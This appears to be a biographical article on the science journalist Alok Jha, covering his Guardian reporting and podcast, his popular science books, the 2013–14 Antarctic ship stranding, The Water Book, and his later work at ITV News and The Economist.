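# Alok Jha: from Guardian science correspondent to science and technology editor of The Economist

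## From Imperial College to the Guardian and the Science Weekly podcast

Alok Jha is a British science journalist and the science and technology editor of The Economist. According to the SXSW London festival, which lists him as a speaker, he also hosts Babbage, The Economist's weekly science and technology podcast. He previously spent more than a decade in daily news, first at the Guardian and then at ITN, which produces ITV News.

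According to an early biography on Edge, a website where scientists and writers publish essays for general readers, Jha arrived at Imperial College London in 1994 determined to go into particle physics, but a year of mathematics put him off. He finished the physics degree, though by then he had turned his attention to writing music reviews for Felix, the student newspaper. He then took Imperial's master's course in science communication, graduating in 1999.

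In a testimonial that Imperial College London publishes, Jha says the course took apart his "rigid scientific view of the world". He argues that thinking like a scientist is useful for someone who wants to be one, but impractical for a journalist who writes for everybody else. The journalist has to look at science from outside and understand how people who are not scientists see it. Testimonials are expected to be favourable, but this one makes a more specific claim than most. On Jha's account, his physics degree had left him with habits he had to unlearn, though it looks like an obvious qualification for a science correspondent.

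His first job, at Research Fortnight, gave him little chance to try this out on the general public. The publication covers science policy, meaning who pays for research and under what rules, and its readers are mostly people whose work depends on those decisions. Jha gained a general audience in 2003, when he joined the Guardian as a science correspondent and helped launch Life, its new weekly science supplement. By the time of the Edge biography, a daily science page had replaced Life, and Jha was writing news, features and comment for it on subjects from botany to space physics.

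### A few stories a week

The Guardian listed 1,737 items on Jha's profile page in January 2012 and 2,028 by December 2013. That is an average of about four items a week from 2003 to the first count, and about three a week between the two counts. These are probably not all articles, since the paper's contributor pages also tend to include podcasts, videos and joint bylines. In early 2012 he was also looking after the Guardian's science website.

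The Mail & Guardian, a South African weekly, ran many of the pieces. One reported a study that attributed 30% of the radical loss of Arctic ice to natural variability in the Atlantic and the rest to humans. Others covered Neanderthal art, Newt Gingrich's campaign promise of a moon base and the question of how to fund it, a universal flu vaccine under test at Oxford, and caffeine as an ingredient in sunscreen. Many of them cover a single newly published result, and the correspondent had to explain by that evening what the researchers had done and why it mattered.

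A blog from late 2006 that carries *Science stories of 2006* (2006) appears to be Jha's and to show in more detail how he worked. His authorship is inferred from the blog's contents, since the writer reports on science for the Guardian, calls the paper's James Randerson a colleague, and reproduces Guardian stories with notes on how they came about. The account below treats the blog as Jha's.

On 30 October 2006 he argued in the Guardian for a British astronaut. Britain was running short of scientists and engineers, and the usual proposal was to pay teachers more. Jha did not dispute that teaching needed attention, but he thought such proposals were timid and that children needed something exciting to draw them towards physics and engineering.

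A few days later he got to try the idea on the prime minister. Tony Blair was about to give a speech on science in Oxford, and Jha had fifteen minutes with him on a train to Didcot. On the blog, Jha described the meeting as very stage-managed. His news story previewed the speech. Blair promised to stand up for science against irrational debate, and gave as examples of the damage the scare over the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and the BSE epidemic in cattle, for which he thought scientists had unfairly taken the blame. He also said that science would matter as much to the next generation's prosperity as economic stability.

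The astronaut question went less well. Blair laughed, said he could see himself as the first Briton on the Moon, and went back to climate change, which he called the new Moon landing for inspiring young people. Jha wrote that the practical detail of climate policy was hardly going to inspire "legions of kids", though he wished it would. To a scientist, climate change may well be the better reason to take up science, but Jha was applying the lesson of his master's course and asking what a bored fourteen-year-old would make of it.

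Later that month he wrote a much angrier comment piece on the same speech. Blair had named animal rights extremists and the people who spread confusion about vaccines and genetically modified crops as the enemies of science. Jha answered that the larger threat came from people who claim to respect the scientific method and then distort or ignore what it produces, and he put Blair's government among them. He had three pieces of evidence:

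- A House of Commons committee had just concluded that ministers used scientific respectability as cover for controversial policies.
- The agency that licenses medicines had decided to let homeopathic remedies carry the names of ailments on their labels, without the trial data that it demands of ordinary drugs.
- Creationism was gaining ground in education. A survey that August had found that a third of British university students believed in it or in intelligent design.

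The first two criticisms of the government are fair. The third is weaker, because ministers don't decide what students believe, although Jha also objected to creationist material in a new science syllabus for pupils up to sixteen. He wanted journalists to see science as the public does when they choose what to tell and how. But in this piece he held ministers to scientists' own standard of evidence and said they shouldn't pick and choose.

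On 7 November 2006, Jha reported on a design for an airliner that nobody outside the airport would hear. Engineers from Cambridge and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had spent three years and £2.3m on it. Their SAX-40 would carry 215 passengers in a body that blends into its wings. The engines sit on top, so the fuselage reflects their noise upwards. The wings have no flaps or slats, which cause much of the noise on landing, and the plane can approach more slowly because its whole body provides lift. The team's simulations gave a noise level of 63 decibels at the airport perimeter, about as loud as a busy street. The team also calculated that the plane would achieve 149 passenger miles per gallon, compared with 121 for a Boeing 777.

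At the launch, Jha asked one of the scientists whether a similar project could aim to cut fuel use instead of noise, since climate change is a bigger problem for people who don't live near a runway. The scientist said it easily could, and Jha reported the exchange on the blog. In the Guardian story, Ann Dowling of Cambridge said more cautiously that dropping the noise target would probably allow further fuel savings.

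In December Jha was in San Francisco for the autumn meeting of the American Geophysical Union, where two groups of researchers presented models of a small nuclear war. Richard Turco, who had coined the phrase "nuclear winter" in the 1980s, and Alan Robock led the work. They assumed an exchange of 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. In the model, the burning cities send up more than five million tonnes of black smoke. Sunlight heats the smoke, which rises into the upper atmosphere, spreads around the world and blocks light from reaching the ground. The Earth cools by 1.25C on average. In earlier models the smoke cleared in about a year, as volcanic dust does, but with better atmospheric data the researchers found that the climate was still disrupted a decade later.

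Jha's story explained all this clearly, along with the estimates of immediate deaths (12 million in India, 9 million in Pakistan) and Robock's view that nuclear weapons were a greater environmental danger than global warming. But it described 50 to 100 bombs as 0.03% of the world's arsenal, and a few paragraphs later put that arsenal at around 30,000 warheads, 100 of which would be 0.3%. The smaller figure makes sense as a share of explosive power, since most modern warheads are far larger than 15 kilotons, but the story did not explain this.

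### Science Weekly

By then Jha was also working in audio. In *The Guardian Science Podcasts*, a post on the physics blog Cosmic Variance in late May, Trodden (2006) wrote that the Guardian had been producing a weekly science podcast for a couple of months. Trodden, a physicist, thought it was a fun idea that other outlets would probably copy. The earliest episode he listed dates from 3 April 2006. Listeners subscribed through iTunes.

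On the podcast, members of the Guardian's science team discussed the week's subjects and interviewed guests who knew more about them. The April episode covered the fight to keep the papers of Robert Hooke, the seventeenth-century experimenter, in Britain. On 1 May the writer Vivienne Parry discussed psychedelic drugs. Three weeks later the guest was David Bodanis, who had just won the Aventis prize for science books with a history of electricity.

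One episode from that November shows how the podcast complemented the rest of Jha's work. The fifteen-minute interview with Blair on a train had presented the prime minister's case in the news pages without challenge, as previews of speeches generally do. For the following Monday's podcast, the team booked Evan Harris, the Liberal Democrats' science spokesman, to respond to the speech. Harris was a good choice because he sat on the Commons committee that was about to publish its report on the government's misuse of evidence. When the report came out two days later, he called abuse of the term "evidence based" a form of fraud. Within about a week, Guardian readers who also listened to the podcast could get Blair's case from the paper, Harris's response from the podcast, and then Randerson's news story on the committee's findings. Jha's own comment piece came after that.

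Jha launched the podcast, which became Science Weekly, and presented more than 300 episodes before he left for ITV News. If the show kept to its weekly schedule, it ran to roughly 400 episodes in those eight years, and he presented about three quarters of them. Colleagues must have presented the others, and the show was a team production from the start. Trodden credited the science team as a whole and named no presenter. Listeners still seem to have connected it with Jha. In October 2026, some twelve years after he left, one podcast directory was still introducing the Guardian's *Science Weekly* as the work of "Alok Jha and the Guardian's science team", above an episode on that year's Nobel prizes.

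### Two books in one year

Quercus, a London publisher, published two popular science books by Jha in 2011. The first, *How to Live Forever*, appeared in February, with a subtitle about 34 other really interesting uses of science. It has 224 pages and 35 chapters, each with a how-to title, such as "How to clone a sheep", "How to boil a planet" and "How to spot a pseudoscientist".

The trick is to offer the reader something to do and introduce the theory along the way. "How to age slower than your twin", for instance, refers to the twin paradox in Einstein's special relativity. A chapter called "Special relativity" would cover the same physics, but its title would put off many readers. A moving clock runs slow compared with one that stays behind, and the difference becomes large close to the speed of light. If one twin flies out and back at 80% of that speed while ten years pass at home, only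 six pass on board, and the traveller returns four years younger than the twin who stayed.

Jha's *The Doomsday Handbook* (2011) followed in October. Its 272 pages describe fifty ways the world could end. Nineteen come under the environment, thirteen under space, and eight under "human threats" such as terrorism and mutually assured destruction. The remaining ten come under technology, genetics and the future. Quercus reissued the book in paperback, with the same contents, as *50 Ways the World Could End* (2014).

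Some of the fifty, such as strangelets, come from the field Jha had once meant to work in. Ordinary atomic nuclei consist of two sorts of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contains a third sort, strange quarks. Nobody has ever seen one. If strangelets exist and are more stable than ordinary matter, one might convert any nucleus it touched into more strange matter, and the process could in principle run through the whole planet. Physicists checked the idea before they switched on new particle colliders and concluded that there was no danger.

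The list also includes "Artificial Superintelligence", meaning a machine far more capable than any human. It is the last of four entries under technology, after cyberwar, biotech disaster and nanotech disaster. Superintelligence was still an unusual subject for a general science book in 2011, three years before Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide public. But its inclusion is weak evidence of how worried Jha was, because the fifty entries also include the death of the bees and a collision between galaxies.

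Yale Scientific's *Book Review* (2013) made a related complaint about the whole book. It found the prose clear and the research sound, but said Jha gave no sense of how the scenarios compared, so the loss of the honeybees and an alien invasion came across as the same kind of problem. It suggested a chart for each section showing the likelihood, impact and time frame of every scenario. The likelihoods would have been hard to estimate honestly, since nobody has a defensible probability for hostile extraterrestrials. The time frames would have been easier and would have helped a lot, since a global pandemic, the second entry in the book, arrived within nine years, while the death of the Sun is about five billion years away.

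### Two awards

Biographies of Jha usually mention two prizes. According to Headline, which later published *The Water Book*, he was named European Science Writer of the Year in 2008 and shortlisted for feature writer of the year at the Association of British Science Writers' awards. Headline is the source for the 2008 title, but it does not name the awarding body or the winning work.

The other prize is much better documented. Headline calls it a science-writing award, which is a little misleading because it went to an animated film. The American Institute of Physics' *Exoplanets, Chemical Elements, Stephen Hawking and other Dynamos* (2014) announced Jha as the winner in the New Media category for "Stephen Hawking's big ideas… made simple", which the Guardian had put online in September 2013. Jha made it with Scriberia, a London animation company. He felt that almost everybody had heard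 of Hawking but too few people knew what Hawking had done. The film covers black holes and the origin of the universe in two and a half minutes.

The committee liked the presentation and called the film an innovative use of the medium. Jha received $3,000, a certificate and an inscribed Windsor chair. In its note on him, the institute also mentioned live broadcasts from Antarctica and a third book in progress, which it described as a human biography of water.

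## The Antarctic expedition of 2013–14 and The Water Book

In December 2013 Jha sailed south for the Guardian with Laurence Topham, who took the photographs and made the videos. They were covering the Australasian Antarctic Expedition, which retraced a voyage the geologist Douglas Mawson had led a century earlier. Their ship got stuck in the ice at Christmas, and Jha later used the trip as the frame for *The Water Book*.

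### The voyage out

In *Ice for Days*, a talk for the live storytelling show The Story Collider, Jha (2017) says he once ended an interview with an Antarctic scientist by jokingly asking to come along next time. Years later the scientist rang from Australia to ask whether he had meant it. Jha said yes, and the scientist told him to see if his newspaper would cover the trip. Jha doesn't name him, but the description fits Chris Turney, a climate scientist at the University of New South Wales, who led the expedition with his colleague Chris Fogwill.

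Persuading people took a year and a half. Jha gave much less thought to what Antarctica would be like, and his preparations consisted of a big coat and some thermals. He and Topham left Bluff, in the far south of New Zealand, on about 8 December aboard the Russian ship Akademik Shokalskiy. He had hardly been on a ship before, and he spent the first couple of days seasick in his bunk.

*The Stranding of the MV Shokalskiy*, which Maciej Cegłowski wrote for his blog, Idle Words, is the most detailed account of what followed and also the most hostile. Cegłowski later interviewed the ship's captain and crew, and he also drew on Turney's book and an investigation by the Sydney Morning Herald.

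Mawson's wooden huts still stand at Cape Denison, but by 2013 ships could no longer get near them because a 70-mile-long iceberg, B-09-B, had settled in the bay and sea ice had built up around it. Three ships had already tried to reach the huts for the centenary and failed. Turney's team drove there instead in small amphibious all-terrain vehicles. On 19 December the first party took five and a half hours to cross 70 kilometres of ice. Jha remembers the drive as 150 kilometres, which is roughly the distance of the return trip. At the huts he climbed a hill alone and thought that he had never been so far from everyone he knew, then remembered that he owed the Guardian a story.

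### Trapped

Most of the passengers never saw the huts. Many were tourists who, according to Cegłowski, had paid more than $17,000 each, and Turney arranged another landing for them at the Hodgeman Islands, on the far side of the iceberg. The islands were a riskier place to stop than the bay, where a strong wind off the land would have blown the ship towards open sea. At the islands, the ship sat in a narrow channel between two sheets of ice attached to the coast, and wind and current tended to push loose ice into its exit route.

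On 24 December the captain, Igor Kiselev, saw ice moving into the channel and at 2.30pm asked for everyone to come back at once. A passenger told the Sydney Morning Herald that Turney heard the request over the radio and then drove six more people out to the islands. The last party returned at 5.35pm. Kiselev later told Cegłowski that an hour would have made the difference. Turney wrote that conditions at the islands had been completely different and that what he found at the ship shocked him.

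In his own accounts, Jha attributed the stranding to the weather. In a dispatch quoted in The Guardian's *Antarctica rescue mission* (2013), he described a Christmas Eve blizzard with 50-knot winds and a ship trapped in ice by morning. In the talk, he remembered a black smudge of cloud on the horizon and again did not mention the late return from the islands.

Sources disagree about how long the passengers waited. Lu's *All Passengers Rescued from Ship Stuck in Antarctic Ice*, a Reuters report, gives the wait as nine days and the day the ship got stuck as 24 December. Jha said on stage that it was twelve days. Eight days is the best-supported figure, because the ship was still ramming its way through the ice on the night of the 24th, Kiselev turned off the engines at 5am on Christmas Day, and the passengers left on 2 January. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority dates the distress message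 to about 7.20am on Christmas Day, Australian eastern time.

There were 74 people on board, and the nearest help was at least two days away. Three ships that could break ice headed towards them. The Chinese Xue Long arrived on Friday 27 December, but AMSA reported that it could not break through. The next day, AMSA released a French ship, L'Astrolabe, from the rescue. By then, Jha recalled, the wind had packed in so much ice that open water was twenty kilometres away, compared with two on the first morning. The Australian Aurora Australis tried on 30 December, but winds of up to 30 knots and heavy snow drove it back, and its crew told AMSA that it risked getting stuck as well.

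The remaining option was the Xue Long's helicopter. On New Year's Eve people from the ship stamped out a landing pad in the snow on the ice and marked it with an H in chocolate powder. The call to leave came on the evening of 2 January. Jha walked out in a line of twelve, each holding the person in front, because the rotors threw up so much snow that nobody could see. Four flights carried twelve people each and a fifth carried four. AMSA heard at 10.05pm that all 52 passengers were aboard the Aurora Australis.

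The 22 crew stayed behind. The wind changed, and by 7 January both the Shokalskiy and the Xue Long, which had also got stuck, were free. The New Daily's *Antarctic ice drama over as ships freed* (2014) reported that AMSA had released the Polar Star, an American icebreaker on its way to help them.

### Filing from the ship

Twitter interviewed Jha for its company blog just before the trouble started. He planned to send an article and photographs every day and two videos a week, and to use tweets and six-second Vine clips for whatever he couldn't fit into the paper. Sending his reports was much harder than writing them. The satellite link worked only from the top of the ship, in the wind, and dropped whenever the ship changed direction. Outside, a full laptop battery could run flat in under an hour.

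In *Tweeting from the Antarctic*, an article for a journalists' trade site, Jha said he and Topham had started wrapping their laptops in their coats. One night he stayed on deck until three in the morning to send one video, which took three attempts. Data cost $20 a megabyte, so sending a 50-megabyte video would have cost $1,000. Jha put the total bill in the tens of thousands of pounds.

Getting stuck solved part of this problem, because a stationary ship doesn't lose its satellite. Jha told Cafébabel's *Alok Jha Trapped in Antarctica* that the connection was never better. It was also the week between Christmas and New Year, when newsrooms have little else to run. CNN, the BBC, ABC and Radio New Zealand asked for interviews, and the journalists put up a tent on top of the ship to do them over Skype. On New Year's Eve, Jha, Topham and Turney appeared on the big screen in Times Square, talking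 to CNN's Anderson Cooper.

By this point Jha was part of the story he was covering. Cegłowski writes that Turney invited journalists from the Guardian and the BBC to publicize the project, and that the Guardian set up a special page for the expedition in exchange. Jha's account of the phone call supports the claim about the invitation. Cegłowski also writes that Turney persuaded the journalists at first not to report that the ship was stuck. If so, they can't have held back the news for long, because the distress call went out within hours.

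The more awkward claim is that Jha did a press officer's job by advising Turney on how to handle the press and telling him that the way to control the story was to fill the news vacuum. The claim is second-hand, since it comes from a critic's account of Turney's book. Jha told Cafébabel that he and Topham had tried to give an honest account by combining several people's versions, because one person's version would not be the true story.

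They still missed the danger from icebergs. The wind moves sea ice, but an iceberg reaches hundreds of metres down, and deep currents carry it through the surface ice almost unhindered. A ship stuck in that ice cannot get out of the way. Jha photographed the icebergs around him because they were beautiful, and says that nobody explained the danger to him until six months later. The crew knew of the danger. Kiselev reported that icebergs came within 370 metres on Christmas morning, and Cegłowski gives this as the reason for the distress call. Lu, like others at the time, reported that nobody was in immediate danger. The crew could have told the passengers more, but the captain's reason for calling for help is a basic fact of the story, and Jha was in a position to find it out because he was on the ship.

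### The dispute over the expedition

The rescue disrupted other people's work. The Aurora Australis had been unloading at Casey, an Australian research station, and left with scientific equipment and supplies still on board. The Xue Long had been on its way to scout a site for a Chinese base. An Australian official quoted in EPL's *Antarctic rescue passengers of research ship back on dry land* put the cost at up to $2.4m, which the government hoped to recover from insurers. Cheerful videos from the stranded ship made researchers elsewhere in Antarctica wonder whether they had given up part of a short summer season to rescue people who were having a party.

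Jha told Cafébabel that any delay in Antarctica does some damage. But he said that the continent "is not owned by anyone", including scientists, and that scientific organisations can be arrogant towards people who go there for other reasons. This fits the lesson he took from his master's course, that a journalist should look at science from outside. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks only researchers should go to Antarctica, but it doesn't address the complaint that this trip was careless. Cegłowski bases most of his case on the three hours after the captain's call.

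The damage was smaller than it looked in January. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Aurora Australis returns with rescued passengers* reports that the ship was diverted for two weeks but still delivered Casey's winter supplies, including more than 912,000 litres of fuel. The researchers nevertheless lost those two weeks. AMSA's Alan Lloyd maintained that the evacuation had been the right decision at the time, though it may look unnecessary in hindsight because the Shokalskiy freed itself within days.

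The other defence of the expedition was its science. It set out to repeat Mawson's observations a century later so that researchers could compare the two sets. While the ship was stuck, oceanographers lowered temperature and salinity probes from the stern, ecologists recorded seals, and ornithologists counted birds from the bridge. Cegłowski, who counted ten scientists on board, thought that little else was possible from a ship that couldn't move. Turney defended the voyage in a letter to *Nature* and, according to Cegłowski, cited its following on social media as a benefit to Antarctic research. The head of the Australian Antarctic Division replied with a letter denying that his organisation had endorsed the scientific programme. The work at Cape Denison was easier to justify because there was a real change to study. Iceberg B-09-B had left a colony of Adélie penguins that once nested beside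 open water with about ten miles of ice to cross.

### The Water Book

After returning home, Jha did research in a library. He told Cafébabel that his next book would treat water as a "cultural object", something people had built ideas and myths around. The idea had started with chemistry. In an interview for the Geological Society's *The Water Book* (2016), he said he had been trying to think of anything other than water with a pH of 7, the neutral point between acid and alkali, when he realised that water is neutral because chemists built the scale around it.

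Headline published Jha's *The Water Book* on 21 May 2015, when he was working for ITV News. The natural sciences take up much of its 384 pages. The book has parts on liquid water on Earth and on ice, then moves on to water elsewhere in the solar system. Jha boards the Shokalskiy at the start and leaves it by helicopter at the end, with the scientific chapters in between as the ship goes south.

Jha's central claim is that water is a very odd substance. In his short BBC Ideas film, *Why water is one of the weirdest things in the universe*, he even says that by the rules of chemistry it should be a gas. The easiest way to test this is to compare water with its chemical relatives. Oxygen, sulphur, selenium and tellurium belong to the same group of the periodic table, and each combines with two hydrogen atoms. The boiling points below for water and hydrogen sulphide come from the Hunt Research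 Group's *Properties of Water*, and the other two come from Wasseranomalien's *Accessible #2*.

| Compound | Relative molecular mass | Boiling point |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen telluride | 130 | −2°C |
| Hydrogen selenide | 81 | −41°C |
| Hydrogen sulphide | 34 | −61°C |
| Water | 18 | 100°C |

The first three boil at lower temperatures as they get lighter, because smaller molecules with fewer electrons attract each other less. Extending a straight line through the boiling points of hydrogen selenide and hydrogen sulphide gives a boiling point for water of about −68°C. Other ways of drawing the line give somewhat different answers, and London South Bank University puts water's boiling point more than 150 degrees above the trend. If water followed this pattern, Earth would have no rivers or seas, only vapour.

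Hydrogen bonds explain the difference. Oxygen pulls on electrons much harder than hydrogen does, so the oxygen end of a water molecule is slightly negative and the two hydrogens are slightly positive. A hydrogen in one molecule then attracts the oxygen in the next. Sulphur pulls on electrons far less than oxygen does, so hydrogen sulphide has little of this extra attraction. The number of bonds also matters. The University of Edinburgh's *Hydrogen Bonding in Water* explains that each oxygen has two hydrogens and two spare pairs of electrons that can bond to other hydrogens, so one molecule can form four bonds. Ammonia, which weighs almost the same, has three hydrogens but only one spare pair, and boils at −33°C. To boil water, you have to supply enough heat to pull the molecules out of their network of bonds.

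The same bonds explain why ice floats. In ordinary ice, each molecule is bonded to four neighbours at fixed angles, which leaves a lot of empty space. Eighteen grams of ice take up 19.65 cubic centimetres, of which the molecules themselves fill only about 7.5. When the ice melts, some of the bonds break and molecules slip into the gaps, so the water takes up only about 18 cubic centimetres. Water therefore expands by about 9% when it freezes, which makes ice less dense than the liquid.

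About 89% of an iceberg sits below the surface. A straight-sided iceberg that stands 50 metres above the sea reaches down about 400 metres, far enough for deep currents to steer it. Jha did not know about this danger while he was on the ship.

He overstates the case in places. The film describes water as expanding when it freezes "unlike any other chemical", but silicon, bismuth and gallium do it too. The word "rules" is also disputed. In *Icy tales of the not so unexpected*, a Times Higher Education review of an earlier book on water by the science writer Philip Ball, the reviewer objected that water is unique but not anomalous. That seems right for the boiling point, which departs from the trend among related compounds for reasons chemists can explain. Other questions are still open. A teaching sheet from the Royal Society of Chemistry describes a denser second form of liquid water, with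 fewer hydrogen bonds, which may help to explain why water is densest at 4°C.

### What the reviewers thought

The reviews were mostly good. In *The Water Book by Alok Jha, book review*, for the Independent, Forbes (2015) thought that Jha knew his science deeply and could explain it well. Forbes picked out the treatment of Leonardo da Vinci, who was fanatical about water, and was most struck by the exotic forms of ice that exist under enormous pressure. Chemistry World's *A flowing narrative* praised the gradual introduction of scientific ideas and described the book as highly readable, with stand-alone chapters that were good for dipping into.

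The book's account of the voyage was popular too. Goldman wrote in *The Magic and the Mystery of Water*, for Pacific Standard, that Jha's struggle with the sea made the book more than a comprehensive textbook. One passage he quotes describes Jha lying on his cabin floor beside an open suitcase, holding two seasickness tablets and trying not to be sick.

The most critical review was Maynard-Casely's *Dripping with science* (2015), in Physics World. She enjoyed the voyage, admired the range of subjects and praised Jha's explanation of how water's lopsided charge matters to living cells. But she found the book a little rushed. At Mawson's huts, for example, Jha goes from the penguins to ice-sheet dynamics, then ice cores, then a summary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She also found some subjects missing, such as the water inside the Earth and "polywater", a supposed new form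 of water that caused a scientific controversy in the 1960s and early 1970s. Any book on water has to leave things out, and she allowed that this complaint might be churlish. She also objected that Jha promises to come back to some topics and then barely does, which is harder to excuse.

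## ITV News, a Wellcome fellowship and the move to The Economist

By the time *The Water Book* came out, Jha had moved to ITV News, a national television news service. He had joined the Guardian in 2003 and stayed for eleven years, which puts the move in 2014, within a year of the rescue from the ice. His title was still science correspondent, but he now led coverage of both science and the environment.

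Jha seems to have left ITV News in 2017. In the second half of that year, ITV News hired Tom Clarke from Channel 4 News as its science editor. According to Daily Nightly's *Tom Clarke departs Channel 4 for ITV News*, Clarke would lead all specialist science coverage, work for television, the website and social media, and contribute to current affairs programmes such as *Tonight*. The announcement doesn't mention Jha, but Clarke took over the coverage Jha had led, in the same year that Jha won a Wellcome Trust fellowship. The description of Clarke's role is therefore a fair guide to what Jha's job had involved.

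### From print to pictures

Jha had already appeared on television while at the Guardian. Chortle's *Here comes the science bit* (2012) named him among the guests on *Dara O Briain's Science Club*, a six-part BBC Two series that looked at one subject per programme from several angles. O Briain is a comedian with a degree in mathematics and theoretical physics.

The first, on 6 November 2012, was about sex, evolution and inheritance. Jha asked whether the Human Genome Project had been worth its $3 billion, or about a dollar for each of the roughly three billion letters of human DNA it had read. BioNews (2012) noted in its review how rarely anyone publicly weighs the cost of research against its value. The reviewer, whose own work relied on the project's results, admitted that people outside the laboratory would probably judge the project by whether it had led to new treatments.

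Jha had learned on his master's course to ask outsider's questions like this one. But new treatments are a harsh test of the genome project, because the sequence is a reference for other researchers, and a drug that starts from it can take decades to reach patients. Much of the project's benefit is that it made experiments cheaper or quicker, which is hard to show to an audience.

Jha became a regular presenter on the series, according to Janklow & Nesbit, his literary agents, and also made documentaries for BBC Radio 4 and the World Service. His biographies mention the radio documentaries but don't name them.

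A television news report leaves less room than a studio programme. Television journalists call it a package, a short film that the correspondent scripts and voices over pictures and interview clips. It often lasts about two minutes. At roughly three words a second, a correspondent who never paused could read 360 words in that time, and the interviews take up part of it. A newspaper story can easily have twice as many words.

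Jha's 2006 Guardian story about a small nuclear war would have lost a lot on television news. A television report might have had room for the cooling and one of the death tolls, but hardly for the physics of the smoke or the comparison with older models. With no real war to film, the producer would have had to use archive film of bomb tests, an animation of the smoke and a scientist at a computer. A newspaper reader could also compare two paragraphs and notice that the story's figures for the world's arsenal didn't match, but a viewer would have heard each figure only once.

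Jha has called the change from print to broadcast "incredibly frustrating". He had already made a short film, a prizewinning animation about Stephen Hawking that is not much longer than a news package, but an animator can draw whatever the script needs, and that film didn't have to be ready for the evening news. He learned the format well enough for the Royal Television Society to publish his advice on how to make a science package.

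Climate change, which was part of his job, is especially difficult to film. Drawing on interviews with British commissioners and producers, Smith (2017) explained why in *Climate Change and Television*. Most television stories need a person the viewer can follow, but the warming comes from billions of sources, and it is hard to attribute any one person's suffering to it. Several interviewees preferred to put the subject into programmes about food, travel or houses, because viewers avoid anything that sounds preachy. That advice is less useful to a news correspondent, who has to report on climate change directly. But a summit or a flood gives a news editor a reason to run the story that day, whereas a documentary maker has to persuade a commissioner that the idea is new.

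### The Wellcome year

Wellcome is a large charitable foundation that funds health research and work that connects the public with science. Wellcome's *Engagement Fellowship for Alok Jha* dates the award to 2017 and says he would "experiment with technology and reimagine models of science journalism". He held the fellowship in 2018. A later biography from the European Science-Media Hub, a European Parliament service for journalists and scientists, says he spent the year researching storytelling formats for complex topics, while one from 5x15, which organises talks, says he spent it developing them.

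A better understanding of the problem can be enough for research, but development ought to produce something other journalists can use. No published format, tool or report from the fellowship has turned up, and Wellcome's entry lists none.

On 12 April 2018 he spoke at two sessions on climate change at the International Journalism Festival in Perugia. One was about connecting science and journalism through digital innovation. In its description of that session, the festival complained that there had been too much focus in recent years on fake news and debunking, at the expense of other urgent questions. The other session invited journalists to work out ways of covering the climate together. In July he gave a talk called "Everything you know about water is wrong" at Bluedot, a music and science festival. Its subject was closer to his book than to his fellowship.

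The closest thing to a result from the fellowship is a remark Jha made two years later, in the European Science-Media Hub's *An Expert's opinion* (2020). He said he had spent recent years studying how to tell complex stories and still had no definitive answers: "we are all making this up as we go along." That is an honest but modest result for a year's funding. A fellowship for experiments should be allowed to fail, but an account of what he tried and why it didn't work would have helped other journalists.

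### Science correspondent at The Economist

Jha was still a Wellcome fellow in July 2018, and by September 2020 he was a correspondent at The Economist. If he completed the full year of the fellowship, he probably started there in late 2018 or 2019. His subjects ranged from cosmology and particle physics to stem cells and climate change, much as they had at the Guardian. His written work is much harder to follow because The Economist prints nearly all its articles without bylines, so his interviews and podcasts are better sources for these years than his articles.

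The 2020 interview is the fullest statement of how he thought the job had changed. Tola (2020), in *Climate change & storytelling*, explains that the Hub had planned to bring a hundred young science communicators to Strasbourg that May for a summer school. When covid-19 stopped it, Tola interviewed three of the invited journalists instead.

Jha said many of his stories ten years earlier had been simpler: he took a single discovery and explained it. Much of his Guardian work fits that description. Readers could now easily find information themselves, so he thought journalists should help them make sense of it. He had once seen journalists mainly as fact-checkers, but scientists could now correct errors publicly themselves. He thought a reporter might do more good by finding experts who had something important to say and weren't being heard.

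He also no longer covered climate science in the narrow sense, and spent more time reading scientific and economic papers about possible solutions. He said this was harder because several routes to lower emissions may be reasonable, and the people who favour them may have different motives, facts and even goals. He described climate change as a layer running through society, where it had once been a specialism. Smith's producers had come to a similar view when they looked for ways to include it in programmes about other subjects.

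Tola also asked whether the subject was urgent enough for journalists to become activists. Jha answered that they shouldn't commit permanently to either strict objectivity or activism. He gave the example of American newspapers, which keep news apart from opinion and give balanced reports of each side. This works as long as everyone acts in good faith, but a politician willing to lie can exploit it, because the paper will report the lie as one side of the argument. Jha compared this to a virus that uses a cell's own machinery to reproduce.

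His remedy was for journalists to stop treating a speaker's power as reason enough to report a false statement. He also wanted them to explain why one source is more reliable than another and show readers how they reached their conclusions. He borrowed a rule from Alan Rusbridger, his former editor at the Guardian, who told journalists to be fair rather than objective.

In 2006 Jha had worked more like the American papers, keeping his criticism of Tony Blair's science speech out of the news story and putting it in a separate comment piece. Under the rule he described in 2020, some of that criticism would have belonged in the news story. The rule is hard to follow because the journalist has to decide which politicians are acting in bad faith, and can get it wrong. Jha's insistence on transparency partly guards against this, since readers who can see the reasoning can reject it. But explaining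 the reasoning takes time, and a two-minute television report has very little.

He was less convincing on the comparison between covid-19 and climate change. He called the pandemic a practice run, a story of the same magnitude on a shorter timescale. The Economist had made the comparison on its cover, asking whether the pandemic could help to flatten the climate curve. Jha explained that governments were about to spend huge sums on restarting their economies and could put the money into clean power instead of coal. That is a good argument about spending, but the slogan is misleading. Flattening an epidemic's curve spreads the cases out so that hospitals can cope, and the epidemic still passes. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, where much of it stays for centuries, so even if emissions flattened, the planet would keep warming until they fell close to zero.

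### The Jab

In 2021 Jha went back to presenting a weekly podcast, this time with Natasha Loder, The Economist's health-policy editor. *The Jab* followed the effort to vaccinate the world against covid-19. Podcasting Today's *The Jab a weekly podcast on global vaccine rollout* (2021) announced half-hour episodes for an initial run of 12 weeks. According to The Economist's *The Jab* (2021), it came out on twenty consecutive Mondays, from 15 February to 28 June. The first eight episodes were also longer than announced, at between 36 and 45 minutes.

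Each episode addressed one question. The first covered three things that would determine life after the pandemic: how well the vaccines worked, whether there were enough of them, and how many people took them. A weakness in any one limits the benefit of the other two. A vaccine that prevents 90% of infections protects only 45% of a population if half the people get it, whether the rest refused it or never had the chance.

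Jha and Loder usually had colleagues in the studio and at least one guest from outside. The guest list was strong, as The Economist's episode notes show:

| Episode | Question | Guest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Are the vaccines effective enough? | Sarah Gilbert, inventor of the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine |
| 3 | Will there be enough? | Adar Poonawalla, head of the Serum Institute of India |
| 5 | How will behaviour change? | Özlem Türeci and Uğur Şahin, founders of BioNTech |
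| 6 | Will America do better than Europe? | Anthony Fauci, chief medical adviser to President Biden |

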